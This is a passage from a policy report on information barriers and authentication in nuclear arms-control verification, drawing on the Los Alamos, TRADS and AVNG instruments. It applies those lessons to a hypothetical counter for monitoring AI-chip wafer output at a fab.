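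Layers multiply protection only if they fail independently. If three independent layers each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. If one fault can disable two of them, the chance is at best one in ten thousand. The demonstration instrument had such a weakness. MacArthur writes that the watchdog should ideally supply the clock pulse for the flip-flops, but in the instrument the computational block supplied it. A bad program in that block could therefore control both the answer and when it appeared.

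Whiteson and MacArthur also rank the ways to close a leak. They prefer to eliminate it, then substitute another method, then block it with hardware or software. They rely on rules for people only as a last resort, because people make mistakes over long operations. The instrument fell short of this standard in one place. The neutron detector stood outside the cabinet in a casing with no interlock, so protecting it and all the detector cables depended on rules about who could approach them.

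### The demonstration at Los Alamos

The United States was helping Russia build a storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, for up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* explains that Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons, while Russia classified the plutonium's isotopic composition and mass. The Russians would be the hosts at Mayak, but in the demonstration at Los Alamos they acted as the inspectors, and the secret item was a pit, the plutonium core of an American weapon.

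Sources disagree about the date of the demonstration. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*, a conference paper from Lawrence Livermore, gives August 2001. The Los Alamos account gives 16 August 2000, and White gives 14–17 August 2000 for the whole event. The year 2000 is almost certainly right, because the Office of Nonproliferation Research and Engineering's *Technology R&D for Arms Control*, a magazine dated spring 2001, has an article on the demonstration. Los Alamos had also specified a successor for the Russian facility by 28 June 2001, the date on its *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*.

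The instrument checked six attributes at once, which took about an hour.

| Attribute | Threshold | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Characteristic gamma-ray lines clearly above background | Medium-sized gamma-ray detector |
| Plutonium is weapons-grade | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | Medium-sized gamma-ray detector |
| Plutonium is old | Last chemical purification before 1 January 1997 | Medium-sized gamma-ray detector |
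| Mass is large enough | 500 grams | Neutron counter, with the isotope ratio |
| No plutonium oxide | Oxide reported only if both detectors find signs of it | Large gamma-ray detector and neutron counter |
| Object is symmetrical | Each of eight groups of neutron detectors within 15% of their average | Neutron counter |

The United States had already made public that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it, so a threshold taken from that figure revealed nothing about the pit on display. The oxide rule prevents false alarms, but it also means a cheat would have to suppress only one of the two signs.

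The Americans first recorded the background radiation and calibrated the detectors. They then measured two unclassified objects in open mode. One was a lopsided stack of fuel-grade plutonium plates, which should have failed the tests for isotope ratio and symmetry. The other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, which should have failed the oxide test. Next they closed the system and measured the pit. The visitors then chose the oxide over the plates for a repeat measurement in closed mode. Finally, the Americans showed that the watchdog shut the system down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and invited the visitors to examine the equipment and question its designers.

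The repeat measurement made it harder to cheat with an instrument that worked correctly only in open mode, because a wrong result for the oxide in closed mode would have exposed it. But a program written to cheat could have identified both test objects from their radiation, shown the correct lights for them and shown green for everything else. The hosts had supplied the test objects, the instrument and its programs. The visitors also had no independent evidence that the container held a pit, and the shutdown showed them only that the power went off, not that the memory was empty.

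Whiteson and MacArthur considered a blind test, in which inspectors present an object whose contents the host doesn't know. They doubted this would always be possible, because a state has to control and track the plutonium inside. Blind tests would be much easier in a fab, since inspectors can buy blank wafers, although the host would want to clean them first.

White reports that the United States certified the system for its own facility and documented it as if Russia were going to authenticate it. According to *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System*, the gamma-ray part was a prototype for demonstration only, and further work would have to produce components that both governments could trust enough to certify. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a barrier can satisfy the host's security officials, but weak evidence that it can satisfy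 a suspicious visitor. The AVNG, which the two countries designed together, went further toward satisfying the visitor.

### TRADS and the Trusted Processor

In 1999, Sandia developed a more compact instrument, the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS), for a possible START III treaty. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes it as a portable, battery-powered device with a single gamma-ray detector. It checks whether an item contains more than a threshold mass of plutonium and whether the plutonium is weapons-grade. Plutonium absorbs much of its own radiation, so the device can estimate only a minimum mass, and the parties may have to set the threshold well below the true mass.

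The barrier in TRADS is a sealed unit called the Trusted Processor, which Sandia also used in the template instrument TRIS. It contains two small computers of the same type. The "red" one analyses the secret spectrum, and the "black" one handles the keypad and display. They communicate by light, and a metal plate between them blocks radio signals and conducts heat to the case. Each connector has its own size, so nobody can plug a cable into the wrong socket. The welded stainless-steel case reduces radio emissions and serves as a tamper-indicating enclosure. To test whether tampering could be detected, Sandia drilled pairs of holes between 1.6 and 4.8 millimetres wide in a test canister and plugged them or welded them shut. Comparing eddy-current scans taken before and after revealed holes that visual inspection could not detect.

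Inspectors can also check the firmware. The inspector types in a key, and the processor combines it with all its firmware to calculate a short code. This code must match the one that an identical processor with known-good firmware calculates from the same key. If the inspector chooses a new key each time, a tampered unit cannot store the right answer in advance. It could still hold a clean copy of the firmware in spare memory and calculate the code from that, so a designer should leave no spare memory. Sandia used the SHA-1 function, which cryptographers have since broken for some purposes, so a new instrument would need a newer algorithm.

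The keypad makes TRADS more flexible than an instrument with only a panel of lights, but it also allows input into the instrument. Nothing could travel from the display to the computers in the Los Alamos design, but in TRADS the black computer passes instructions to the red one. The host therefore has to be sure that no sequence of keys can make the red computer release more than "yes", "no" or "failure".

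### A barrier for a wafer-carrier counter

This design for a carrier counter is an inference from these instruments. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has built or tested it. The example fab makes 20,000 accelerator wafers a month, which fill 800 carriers. All of these wafers leave through one shipping station, where a robot moves them from the plant's carriers into shipping boxes. Once a month, the counter reports whether more than 20,500 wafers have left.

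The counter's raw signal comes from two sensors. When a carrier docks, a light beam shows which of its 25 slots are full, and a scale under the shelf weighs the carrier before and after the robot empties it. A resolution of 50 grams, less than half the weight of a wafer, is enough for the scale. Neither sensor can detect the circuits. The counter doesn't read wafer codes, because a host that sent the same wafers through twice would only raise its own total. If the count were used in the wafer balance, the counter would need to read the codes, because the host could then send one carrier through twice to hide another that had left by a different door.

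**Processing.** A small processor converts each reading into a number of wafers and adds it to a running total. If the two sensors disagree, or either reading makes no sense, the processor counts the carrier as full and adds 25. A host therefore can't lower its total by blinding a sensor, and sensor errors add little to an honest host's total because most of its carriers are full. The processor can be very simple. White reports that a later American instrument used a single 8-bit microcontroller for its computing.

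The counter needs 15 bits to store the total, enough for any number up to 32,767. It keeps each carrier's readings in memory only until the next carrier arrives. It stores no times, carrier numbers or daily subtotals, so someone who broke in would learn only the month's output so far.

**Output and update interval.** Every 30 days, a timer that the processor cannot influence lets a flip-flop change once. An optical fibre carries the answer to a red and a green light, which have their own power supply. The processor then resets the total to zero. If the fab exceeds the limit on day 25, the lights don't change until day 30. A separate health light, updated weekly, shows whether the counter is working.

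**Power loss.** At Los Alamos, even a brief power loss would have meant recalibrating the whole system and repeating any checks already made with the doors open, but the pit could still have been measured again. A counter that erased its memory in every power cut could lose a month's total, and the wafers would no longer be there to recount. A battery inside the sealed case would therefore preserve the total and run the sensors during a plant outage. If anyone opened the case, switches would disconnect the battery, erasing the total and turning the health light red until both sides attended a restart. The station would have two such counters, with separate cases and batteries, so a single failure would not lose the month's total.

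### How the counter could fail

The host mainly fears a hidden program that sends production data through the lights. The amount it could send depends on how often a light can change and who controls the timing. The figures below are upper limits on that amount.

| Light | Most that a hidden program could send in a year |
|---|---|
| Monthly result, timed by the independent clock | 12 bits |
| Monthly result, with the processor free to choose the minute within an hour | 83 bits |
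| Health light that can change once a week | 52 bits |
| Health light that can change once a day | 365 bits |
| Health light that can change once a second | About 31 million bits |

Twelve monthly totals at 15 bits each take 180 bits, so a daily health light, at one bit a day, could reveal all of them. A weekly light and the monthly result together could reveal about four. The health light is therefore a bigger risk than the result, although it seems unrelated to production. The host could wire the light to only the battery and the case switches so that the processor could not control it, but then it would not show when the processor had crashed.

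Brightness can also carry information. In the Los Alamos design, a cable supplied the display with power from inside the cabinet, bypassing the optical fibres. A program that varied the computers' workload might have dimmed the lights in the same rhythm, too faintly for the eye to notice but perhaps enough for a light meter to detect. The separate power supply for the counter's lights prevents this kind of leak.

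The monitoring party mainly fears that a counter will miss carriers. Nobody sees the total, so a counter that misses one carrier in a hundred looks the same as one that misses none. The rule of adding 25 does not help if the docking switch sticks, because then neither sensor takes a reading. Inspectors would have to test one of the two counters while the other kept the month's total. The host would erase the first counter and dock a specially shaped test carrier, which would power a numerical display through switches like those at Los Alamos. If the counter missed 1% of carriers at random, 100 passes would give a 63% chance of seeing at least one miss. Raising that to 95% would take 300 passes, or five hours at a minute each. The test would still miss a fault that occurred only with the plant's ordinary carriers.

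Cutting the counter's power after every fault protects the host's secrets, but it also gives the host an easy way to blind the monitor on purpose. The host could leave the mains off until both batteries ran out, or shake the cases until the switches opened. The list of tools limits how many wafers the host could hide this way. Seven scanners can expose at most 21,000 wafers a month, so a blind month could hide 500 wafers above the limit, or about 19,200 good dies. But a host that had held back 500 wafers a month for a year could ship 6,000 extra wafers in one blind month.

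A lock on the shipping station could hold carriers until at least one counter was working again, so the host would delay its own deliveries by causing a shutdown. But the lock would also let the monitoring party stop the fab's shipments if that party found a way to trip the switches. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron's *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* describes the host's first concern as protecting sensitive information without interfering in the plant's efficient operation. The agreement could let inspectors count carriers by hand during a fault, which is feasible at about 27 a day.

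The host can look for leaks by hiring people to attack the instrument. *A Vulnerability Assessment of a General Attribute Measurement System* (Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson, 2001) describes such an assessment as a way for a host to find out whether its secrets are safe. The first trials should also use data whose loss would do little harm. NNSA notes that American and British teams could test unproven techniques on real warheads because their 1958 defence agreement already allowed them to share any information a failed technique might reveal. A foundry could start with a production line for an obsolete chip.

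### Whether a limited sensor needs a barrier

The barrier may be unnecessary if an instrument can physically measure only what the parties have agreed to reveal. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check whether certain containers emitted neutrons, an attribute that contained no classified information, according to the Office of Nonproliferation Research and Engineering. Whiteson and MacArthur's ranking also supports this approach, since it puts eliminating a leak ahead of blocking it. An instrument without a barrier is also much easier to authenticate. For example, an inspector can test a scale by putting a known weight on it and watching the pointer.

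Some researchers have tried to extend the idea to warheads by arranging the measurement so that a genuine item gives a featureless result and only a fake produces a pattern. R&D World describes one such method, CONFIDANTE, which lets the monitoring party take the measurement in real time without access to sensitive design data.

The argument for keeping a barrier is that a harmless quantity can become sensitive when someone records it continuously. Suppose the shipping station had only an open scale. At 800 carriers a month, one would arrive about every 54 minutes, and a log of arrivals would show stoppages and the surge before a product launch. A sensitive scale might also pick up vibrations from nearby machines.

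How much of a barrier an instrument needs therefore depends largely on whether it keeps a record. An inspector who weighs a few closed carriers at the gate during a visit needs no barrier. A scale that runs all year needs at least a sealed register that nobody can read between agreed dates, which is a simple barrier. The balance check that compares wafers with good and rejected dies needs a full barrier, because it has to combine the exact counts that reveal the yield.

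## Designing and choosing the instrument together

Certification and authentication conflict because the host and the monitoring party each want to be the last to inspect the instrument privately, and only one of them can be. Arms controllers have responded by changing who builds the instrument and how the parties choose which copy to use.

### Who builds it

In most IAEA safeguards inspections, the agency designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. But when an instrument measured a plutonium pit at Los Alamos in 2000, the American hosts had done everything, and the Russian visitors had little opportunity to authenticate it. In a 2012 paper on authenticating and certifying equipment at the same time, MacArthur and colleagues prefer joint development, in which the parties design the instrument together, cooperate as far as they can on building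 and testing it, and each keep an identical reference copy.

A fab would have trouble accepting an instrument that inspectors had built alone, because the foundry would have to examine every part of a foreign device, and its customers and toolmakers would probably want to do the same. The Trilateral Initiative considered a similar arrangement in the 1990s, with the IAEA building the equipment and the states reviewing it. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2010 report by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo for the British non-profit VERTIC, the working group thought a review might take as long as 18 months. A software update could restart the review.

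A counter built by the foundry would be ready sooner, since foundries routinely install sensors and write control software. But the monitoring party would rely on a device made by the party it suspects.

Even in a joint project, the host is likely to supply the hardware. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, explains that this is because any equipment inside the host's plant must meet safety, health and security rules unrelated to the agreement. A fab has such rules about particles, static electricity and flammable gases. So joint development mostly means that the monitoring party takes part in the design, can read every drawing and has some way to check that the host built what the drawings show.

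### The Trilateral Initiative

The main trial of joint development grew out of the Trilateral Initiative. The United States and Russia were releasing plutonium from their weapons programmes, and the IAEA wanted to verify it without learning weapon secrets. The partners decided to accept the plutonium in its classified form and check a few facts about it. Waiting for the owners to recast it into unclassified shapes would have been slow and expensive. The partners also considered the security risks too high if they tried to confirm that the plutonium came from weapons or to monitor arms reductions directly.

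A joint technical team started work in December 1997 (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*). It agreed on three attributes: the item contains plutonium, the plutonium is weapons-grade (a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1), and its mass is above a threshold.

The Americans built a first prototype for a workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999, and the team then wrote joint requirements for a more complete instrument. The American prototypes sometimes failed in secure mode but worked in open mode. The engineers lost a lot of time looking for causes because nobody could see the diagnostic data in secure mode. A fab monitor would have the same problem. Langner and colleagues suggest a display of error codes that only the host can read, behind a one-way link so that the host can't send anything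 back into the instrument. In a fab, the monitoring party would also want to know in advance what each code means, because the host could cause a fault and blame it on a code nobody else could see.

The Initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement. The American side wanted to submit whole pits, and the Russian side wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls. Russia's governor at the IAEA asked Moscow for authority to negotiate and did not get it. New administrations in both countries had other priorities. The working group reported finding no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job, but Cliff and colleagues note that the group left open what would happen after an anomaly and how an inspector could know that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

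To address tampering, the group preferred to have the states build several copies of the instrument and the IAEA take one away to examine, then seal the rest. Random selection, described below, is a more careful version of this idea.

### Building the AVNG at Sarov

Work on the instrument continued after the Initiative ended. According to Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, the United States, Russia and the IAEA all took part in the initial design, the United States paid, and VNIIEF, the Russian weapons institute at Sarov, built and demonstrated the system. VNIIEF worked under a contract with Los Alamos, with help from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory.

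*Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) describes a shielded room 3.7 metres long, with separate compartments for the detectors and the electronics. A sealed container of plutonium sits inside a ring of 164 helium-filled tubes that count neutrons, while a germanium detector records gamma rays. By 2005 the Russians had made most of the main units and debugged most of the software, but were waiting for Los Alamos to export the measuring equipment. They adapted an American analysis program for each kind of radiation, one from Livermore and one from Los Alamos.

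Smith and MacArthur note that the Russians used a whole room where the Americans had used shielded cabinets, and relied more than the Americans on software to control access to information. Luke, who worked on the project at Livermore, still found the two countries' barriers similar. He thinks this is because both were protecting the same information.

The AVNG had an open mode for unclassified test items and a secure mode that displayed only lights. Photoelectric sensors allowed open mode only when they detected grooves cut into the test container. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how two computers kept the measurement identical in both modes. The control computer read the groove sensors and the door switches. The measurement computer made the measurement and could receive no information from the control computer, so a cheating program on it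 would have had only the radiation as a clue to whether the item was secret.

*Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, by Livke, Hauck and colleagues, describes how the test items were made. The Mayak plant dissolved eight spent fuel assemblies from two types of reactor to obtain plutonium oxide with the right isotope ratios. Technicians sealed it in welded steel containers. A second institute measured the contents, a third calculated the errors, and the Russian standards agency gave the results a ten-year certification.

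| Test source | Plutonium | Ratio of Pu-240 to Pu-239 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 kg | 0.072 | Passes on ratio, fails on mass |
| 2 | 3.48 kg | 0.072 | Passes on both |
| 3 | 1.00 kg | 0.254 | Fails on both |
| 4 | 2.01 kg | 0.107 | Passes narrowly on mass, fails narrowly on ratio |

The expected results follow from the AVNG's thresholds, a mass above 2 kg and a ratio below 0.1.

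### Three days in June 2009

The Russians demonstrated the finished system in June 2009. The AVNG was in a secure area, so the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site and followed by telephone. They watched each morning's video in the afternoon, with Russian experts beside them to answer questions.

A recorded video is weak evidence unless the viewers know when the host filmed it. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes the precautions the observers took. Each morning they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and then looked for it in the video. They telephoned requests for the operators to smile and wave, and chose which plutonium source the operators measured next. They also asked for a calibration with the empty container in place of the proper one, which failed, as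 it should have.

In open mode, the AVNG showed the correct lights for the 1 kg and 3.5 kg sources. It also showed the correct lights for an imitator that emitted neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays but contained no plutonium. On the third day, the operators measured the source with the high isotope ratio in open mode, then filled in the grooves on its container so that the AVNG would treat it as classified. They closed the doors, armed the alarms and measured it again. Finally, they opened doors at the wrong moment, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut itself down as designed.

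The demonstration gave the American side more reason to trust the instrument than the visitors to Los Alamos had in 2000. The observers had followed the design for years at joint meetings. American analysts had confirmed the properties of the test sources, and the observers could check that the seals on the sources were intact. The secure-mode measurement also used an item that should fail two of the three tests, so the observers would have noticed a panel wired always to show green.

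It still had gaps. Kondratov and colleagues list only one plutonium measurement in secure mode, and the host knew what was in the container. They list none of the fourth source, which was closest to both thresholds and so the hardest to classify correctly. The telephone requests showed that the video was recent, but not that the computers in it matched the drawings. Thron and colleagues claim increased confidence rather than proof, and write that authentication will generally depend on many layers of such measures.

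### What the project showed about working together

The AVNG was only partly a joint development. MacArthur and colleagues say it only partially demonstrated the method and explored some of the issues. The Americans helped write the specifications, supplied parts and reviewed plans, but the Russians built the only machine, and the observers never entered the room that contained it.

Luke thinks the project succeeded as far as it did because its scope was narrow. Both governments had already agreed on the three attributes and assumed that all three needed an information barrier. Russia therefore didn't have to analyse what each measurement might reveal with the Americans present, and Luke believes Russia would not have admitted them to such a discussion. The experts met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly conference calls and emailed freely. Even so, Luke's biggest lesson is that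 the two sides could have communicated more.

He also thought the work took much too long. Staff left during the project and their replacements had to catch up, and budgets and policymakers caused delays that the engineers could not control. The team that wrote the requirements had started in December 1997, eleven and a half years before the demonstration. A fab process would have gone through several generations in that time, and a monitor designed for the first would need at least a new review for the last.

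Luke also dismisses general research into "advanced information barriers" as a waste of resources. He argues that a barrier has to fit particular measurements under a particular agreement, with a detailed analysis of how each secret could escape. On this view, it would be premature to design a fab monitor before governments have agreed on what to limit. But waiting would also cause problems, because under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, AI chip production would stop wherever monitoring was not in place, and a stoppage of even one year would be hard to sustain politically. Luke suggests a reasonable compromise, in which each side does much more work alone first and joint design begins when the agreement has taken shape.

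Britain did this kind of work alone on its own warheads after 2000. Its scientists measured retired and active types in a classified setting and concluded that an expert might be able to reconstruct design information from the raw data. A foundry could run the same experiment by putting candidate sensors on one of its lines, giving the recordings to yield engineers who had never worked there, and asking them what they could infer. It would not need a treaty or a foreign partner, and it would learn which sensors to reject before negotiations began.

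Joint work on hardware is harder than joint work on paper. *Joint Development* (MacArthur, 2011), a set of slides, calls true collaboration on fabrication difficult. If one side supplies an instrument, the other can watch it being made, receive or build an identical one, or pick at random from a collection of parts. Joint development is expensive and slow, and it requires a lot of paperwork and travel. MacArthur adds that it shows whether an instrument could work but not whether it is working, and that it can give the partners a false sense of security.

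For a fab, the collaboration would also involve more people. In MacArthur and colleagues' scheme, both sides reject "black boxes", meaning any element that one party doesn't fully understand. A commercial sensor that detects wafers in a carrier is a black box, since its maker normally keeps the circuit and firmware secret. The parties would have to persuade a sensor maker to publish its design or build a cruder sensor themselves, which is realistic for a light beam and a scale.

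### From joint design to use in six steps

MacArthur and colleagues combine joint development with random selection. Their procedure lets each side inspect in private, but neither can touch the instrument after the other has approved it. It would work as follows for the wafer counter from the previous section.

1. **Joint development.** Both sides agree on the circuit, the parts list, the software and the operating procedures, and each keeps a reference copy.
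2. **Host certification.** The foundry builds several copies and examines all of them in private.
3. **Random selection.** The monitoring party picks one copy for use and one or more to take home. The parties seal the rest together and store them as spares.
4. **Hardware authentication.** In its own laboratory, the monitoring party compares the copies it took home with the agreed design.
5. **Functional testing.** The two sides test the chosen counter together inside the fab.
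6. **Use.** The counter begins monitoring the shipping station.

The foundry has certified every copy of the counter, so whichever one the monitoring party picks is safe. The monitoring party never opens the copy in use, but it can inspect the others as a sample. Nobody outside the foundry needs to touch the chosen counter after certification.

The procedure fails if either side loses track of the copies. The foundry has to keep all of them under its control from certification until the draw, and the monitoring party has to watch its chosen counter from the draw until it goes into service. The monitoring party also has to make sure nobody swaps the other copies on the way to its laboratory. The chosen counter would be easier to watch if the parties held the draw beside the shipping station and installed the counter within the hour.

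MacArthur and colleagues leave the draw to the monitoring party. The host might prefer a draw that neither side controls, in case the monitoring party planted something in one copy during the joint design work. With ten copies numbered 0 to 9, for example, each side could write down a digit, both could reveal their digits at the same moment, and the last digit of the sum would decide the copy. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its digit at random.

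The paper considers only cases where both governments want the agreement to work. It also assumes that reciprocity will restrain the host, which will be the monitoring party at the next visit. That restraint would be weaker for chips, because Taiwan has most of the advanced fabs and might have no right to monitor anyone.

### Ten copies, three taken apart

The protection that random selection gives can be worked out. Suppose the foundry makes ten counters, the parties put one into use, and the monitoring party takes three apart. The other six are spares. The host secretly alters *k* of the ten so that they undercount, and taking a counter apart always reveals the change. The host succeeds if the counter in use is an altered one and the three taken apart are all clean:

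P = (k / 10) × C(10 − k, 3) / C(9, 3)

C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. If the host alters two copies, the chance is 2/10 × 56/84, or about 13%.

| Copies altered | Altered counter in use, undetected | Monitoring party finds an altered copy | Altered copies stay among the spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
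| 5 | 6.0% | 91.7% | 2.4% |

The host's best choice is to alter two counters, but there is then a 53% chance that the monitoring party will have an altered counter in its own laboratory. A host that wanted to avoid exposure would alter only one.

Taking apart more of the ten copies helps only up to a point. If the monitoring party took six apart, the host would alter one copy and still have a 10% chance of success, and examining more of the others would not lower that chance. To reduce it, the foundry has to make more copies. With twenty copies, the host's best chance is about 7% if six are taken apart and nearly 12% if only three are.

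The result also depends on how often the inspectors notice alterations. If they notice an alteration only half the time, a host that alters five of the ten has a 23% chance of success. The next section considers how well anyone can inspect the chips inside.

If the parties replace the counter every year and draw from ten new copies, the host can alter one copy each year, with a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of discovery. If it keeps trying until it succeeds or is discovered, it has a one-in-four chance of succeeding. Taking apart six copies instead of three would double the yearly chance of discovery without changing the yearly chance of success, so the host's overall chance of success would fall to one in seven.

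Making ten copies is realistic for a counter the size of a shoebox, but it would have been impractical for the AVNG, which had 164 neutron tubes and its own room. Thron and colleagues note that the AVNG's modular design might allow random selection of components instead. An inspector who discovers an alteration months after a warhead measurement may have no warhead left to measure again. A fab counter runs for years, though, and the monitoring party should know within weeks whether the copies it took home were unaltered. The parties would need a rule for those weeks, perhaps that inspectors count a share of the carriers by hand until the laboratory reports.

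Choosing a copy at random doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. If the monitoring party missed a weakness in the agreed design, all ten copies have it.

### Testing with permission to share secrets

The partners also have to test the design before they rely on it, and a test on real secrets could leak them if the barrier fails. The United States and Britain ran the longest programme of such tests. The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement already allowed them to exchange anything that a failed barrier might reveal.

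British interest in warhead verification followed the government's 1998 Strategic Defence Review, and joint work with the United States began in October 2000. Six months later, American teams were measuring British warheads and components during a dismantlement programme. At Livermore in 2005, experts from both countries measured classified and unclassified American objects without knowing what they were. The experts all received the full data and judged as a group whether each object matched a declaration, and only then learned what the objects were. This is a demanding test of whether a measurement misleads people, and it works only when the host can eventually disclose what was measured.

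The agreement also allowed the teams to improvise. In a 2008 exercise at a British weapons plant, the planners had no information barrier, so a physicist from Livermore performed its functions by hand, according to NNSA. Without the agreement, giving the physicist that role would have caused the kind of leak a barrier is meant to prevent.

Much of the programme concerned measurements, but experience led the partners towards joint design. In 2013 the two countries began to develop a radiation portal monitor together, partly to demonstrate how to certify and authenticate the same device. By 2015, when NNSA's account ends, they had not yet demonstrated it in a weapons plant. Their exercises can reveal a clumsy procedure or an instrument that fails in a busy building, but because the partners are close allies, the exercises cannot show how a host would behave if it wanted to deceive the other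 side.

### Testing without it

Britain had no such protection with Norway. The two countries started the UK–Norway Initiative in 2007. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in his preface to Cliff and colleagues' report that it was the first time a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state had done this kind of work together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so a leak would have breached an international obligation as well as being a security failure.

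As one of their joint projects, the teams designed an information barrier, a gamma-ray instrument that shows only a red or green light. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, it had to recognise a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium. The source was not secret, so a fault would not have disclosed sensitive information, but the exercise did not show how the instrument would perform on a real weapon.

The United States and China have nothing like the 1958 agreement, and no government could sign one that released the secrets of TSMC and its customers. The Norwegian and Russian projects are therefore closer precedents than the British one. The partners in both projects chose test objects that contained no secrets. The table applies this approach to a wafer counter. Its entries are inferences, and nobody appears to have tried any of them for this purpose.

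| Where to test | What a leaky counter could reveal | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory bench with blank wafers, in either country | Nothing about production | How the counter copes with a working plant |
| Production line for an old chip | Output of an old product | Whether an advanced fab would accept the equipment |
| Research fab in a third country, such as imec in Belgium | Activity of the companies that use it | Performance at high volume |
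| Advanced line, with only the host's staff present | Nothing to the other side | Whether the host reports the results honestly |

The first two could begin without a treaty, but American rules restrict how US citizens may support advanced chip production in China, so engineers who helped install a counter in a Chinese fab might need a licence. The parties could follow the rows in order and stop if the instrument leaked information or miscounted. The last row would follow the British example of measuring one's own warheads first. If the host then invited the other side to watch by video, the baggage tags and telephone calls from Sarov would be useful again.

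### Dummy wafers

A wafer counter should be much easier to test on site than a warhead instrument. A blind test of a warhead instrument would need a source with several kilograms of plutonium or uranium, kept in the host's plant, and MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how an inspector could put one into the instrument without the host knowing which it was. Langner and colleagues add that the best test objects would come from the stockpile, but inspectors can't verify those without learning classified information. Unclassified substitutes may be quite unlike the real items. For example, the AVNG's containers hold oxide powder, while a pit is metal.

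Neither difficulty applies to a counter that uses a light beam and a scale. Inspectors can buy blank wafers from an independent supplier, and such a counter cannot distinguish them from finished ones. They could load a test carrier out of the host's sight, with any number of wafers from 0 to 25 in any slots, and compare the counter's display with their own record. A counter that only repeated the host's declared figures would get most carriers wrong. A few hundred wafers would cost far less than a set of certified plutonium sources, and inspectors could repeat the test every month.

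The argument holds only for sensors that can't tell a dummy from a product. The simplicity of the scale helps the monitoring party as well as the host, because software that can't distinguish a test from normal work can't cheat selectively. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated this way until American regulators exposed it in 2015. Their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the full exhaust controls only then. Other clues might reveal a test to a counter, such as the test carrier's shape or the switch that turns on the numerical display. The AVNG kept such signals away from its measurement computer, and the counter's processor shouldn't receive them either. It also shouldn't have a clock that would reveal when inspectors usually visit.

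Testing a camera that recognises accelerators by measuring their dies requires patterned wafers, and the most realistic ones belong to the host's customers. Inspectors could order wafers with an artificial grid of large rectangles from a third-country foundry, but a program that identified real products by finer details would treat these wafers differently, as a program in the AVNG could have treated oxide differently from metal. The monitoring party could ask to use rejected product wafers, but it would again be relying on test objects supplied by the host.

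The host also has reason to limit testing, because a foreign wafer can carry metal traces that would contaminate a production tool. The fab would probably allow dummy wafers only at the shipping station, where the finished wafers have already left the sensitive equipment. Inspectors could then use dummies to test a counter at the exit, but not one mounted on a lithography machine. To test that one, they would have to use wafers that the fab had cleaned itself, and watch them from the cleaning bath to the load port.

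## Checking the electronics inside the instrument

Tests with dummy wafers can't reveal everything a counter's electronics can do. A modern controller chip contains far more transistors than counting requires, and nobody can see them all without destroying the chip. If the host had altered the chip or its firmware (the program stored inside it), the counter could pass every monthly test and still miss carriers after some rare event. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that someone who alters a chip can make the trigger so rare that realistic tests never set it off.

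Arms inspectors have mostly avoided this problem by using very simple instruments. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice under New START. Inspectors used a neutron counter, mainly to confirm that there was no nuclear material on certain missiles and bombers. The host stored the counter between inspections and could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination with inspectors present. The inspectors themselves did little more than check whether the counter responded to a radioactive source. A counter that has to keep a production total secret needs more electronics and a closer check.

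### When the host makes chips

In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser, who studies nuclear verification, says that a host that owns the warhead, builds the instrument and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". A host with an advanced fab might do the same with an instrument that someone else built. Its engineers could copy a commercial controller, add a circuit and seal the result in a package with the original markings. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a patch 0.1 millimetres on each side has room for a million extra transistors.

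Chip-security researchers usually assume an opponent weaker than a foundry under suspicion. Dorschel and colleagues, for example, study someone who can only swap one ready-made circuit block for another from the same library. They write that no practical defence is feasible against an opponent with essentially no restrictions, and a suspect foundry comes close to being one. The parties could reduce the risk by buying the instrument's chips from a third country, but they would still need to show that the host had not replaced those chips later.

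### Photographing a chip and comparing it with its design

The most direct check is to photograph a chip's circuits and compare them with the design file. This normally destroys the chip, so it suits the randomly selected copies that the monitoring party takes home. X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, can image the circuits in an intact chip, but inspectors cannot take a synchrotron to a fab. Infrared cameras are portable but resolve much less detail.

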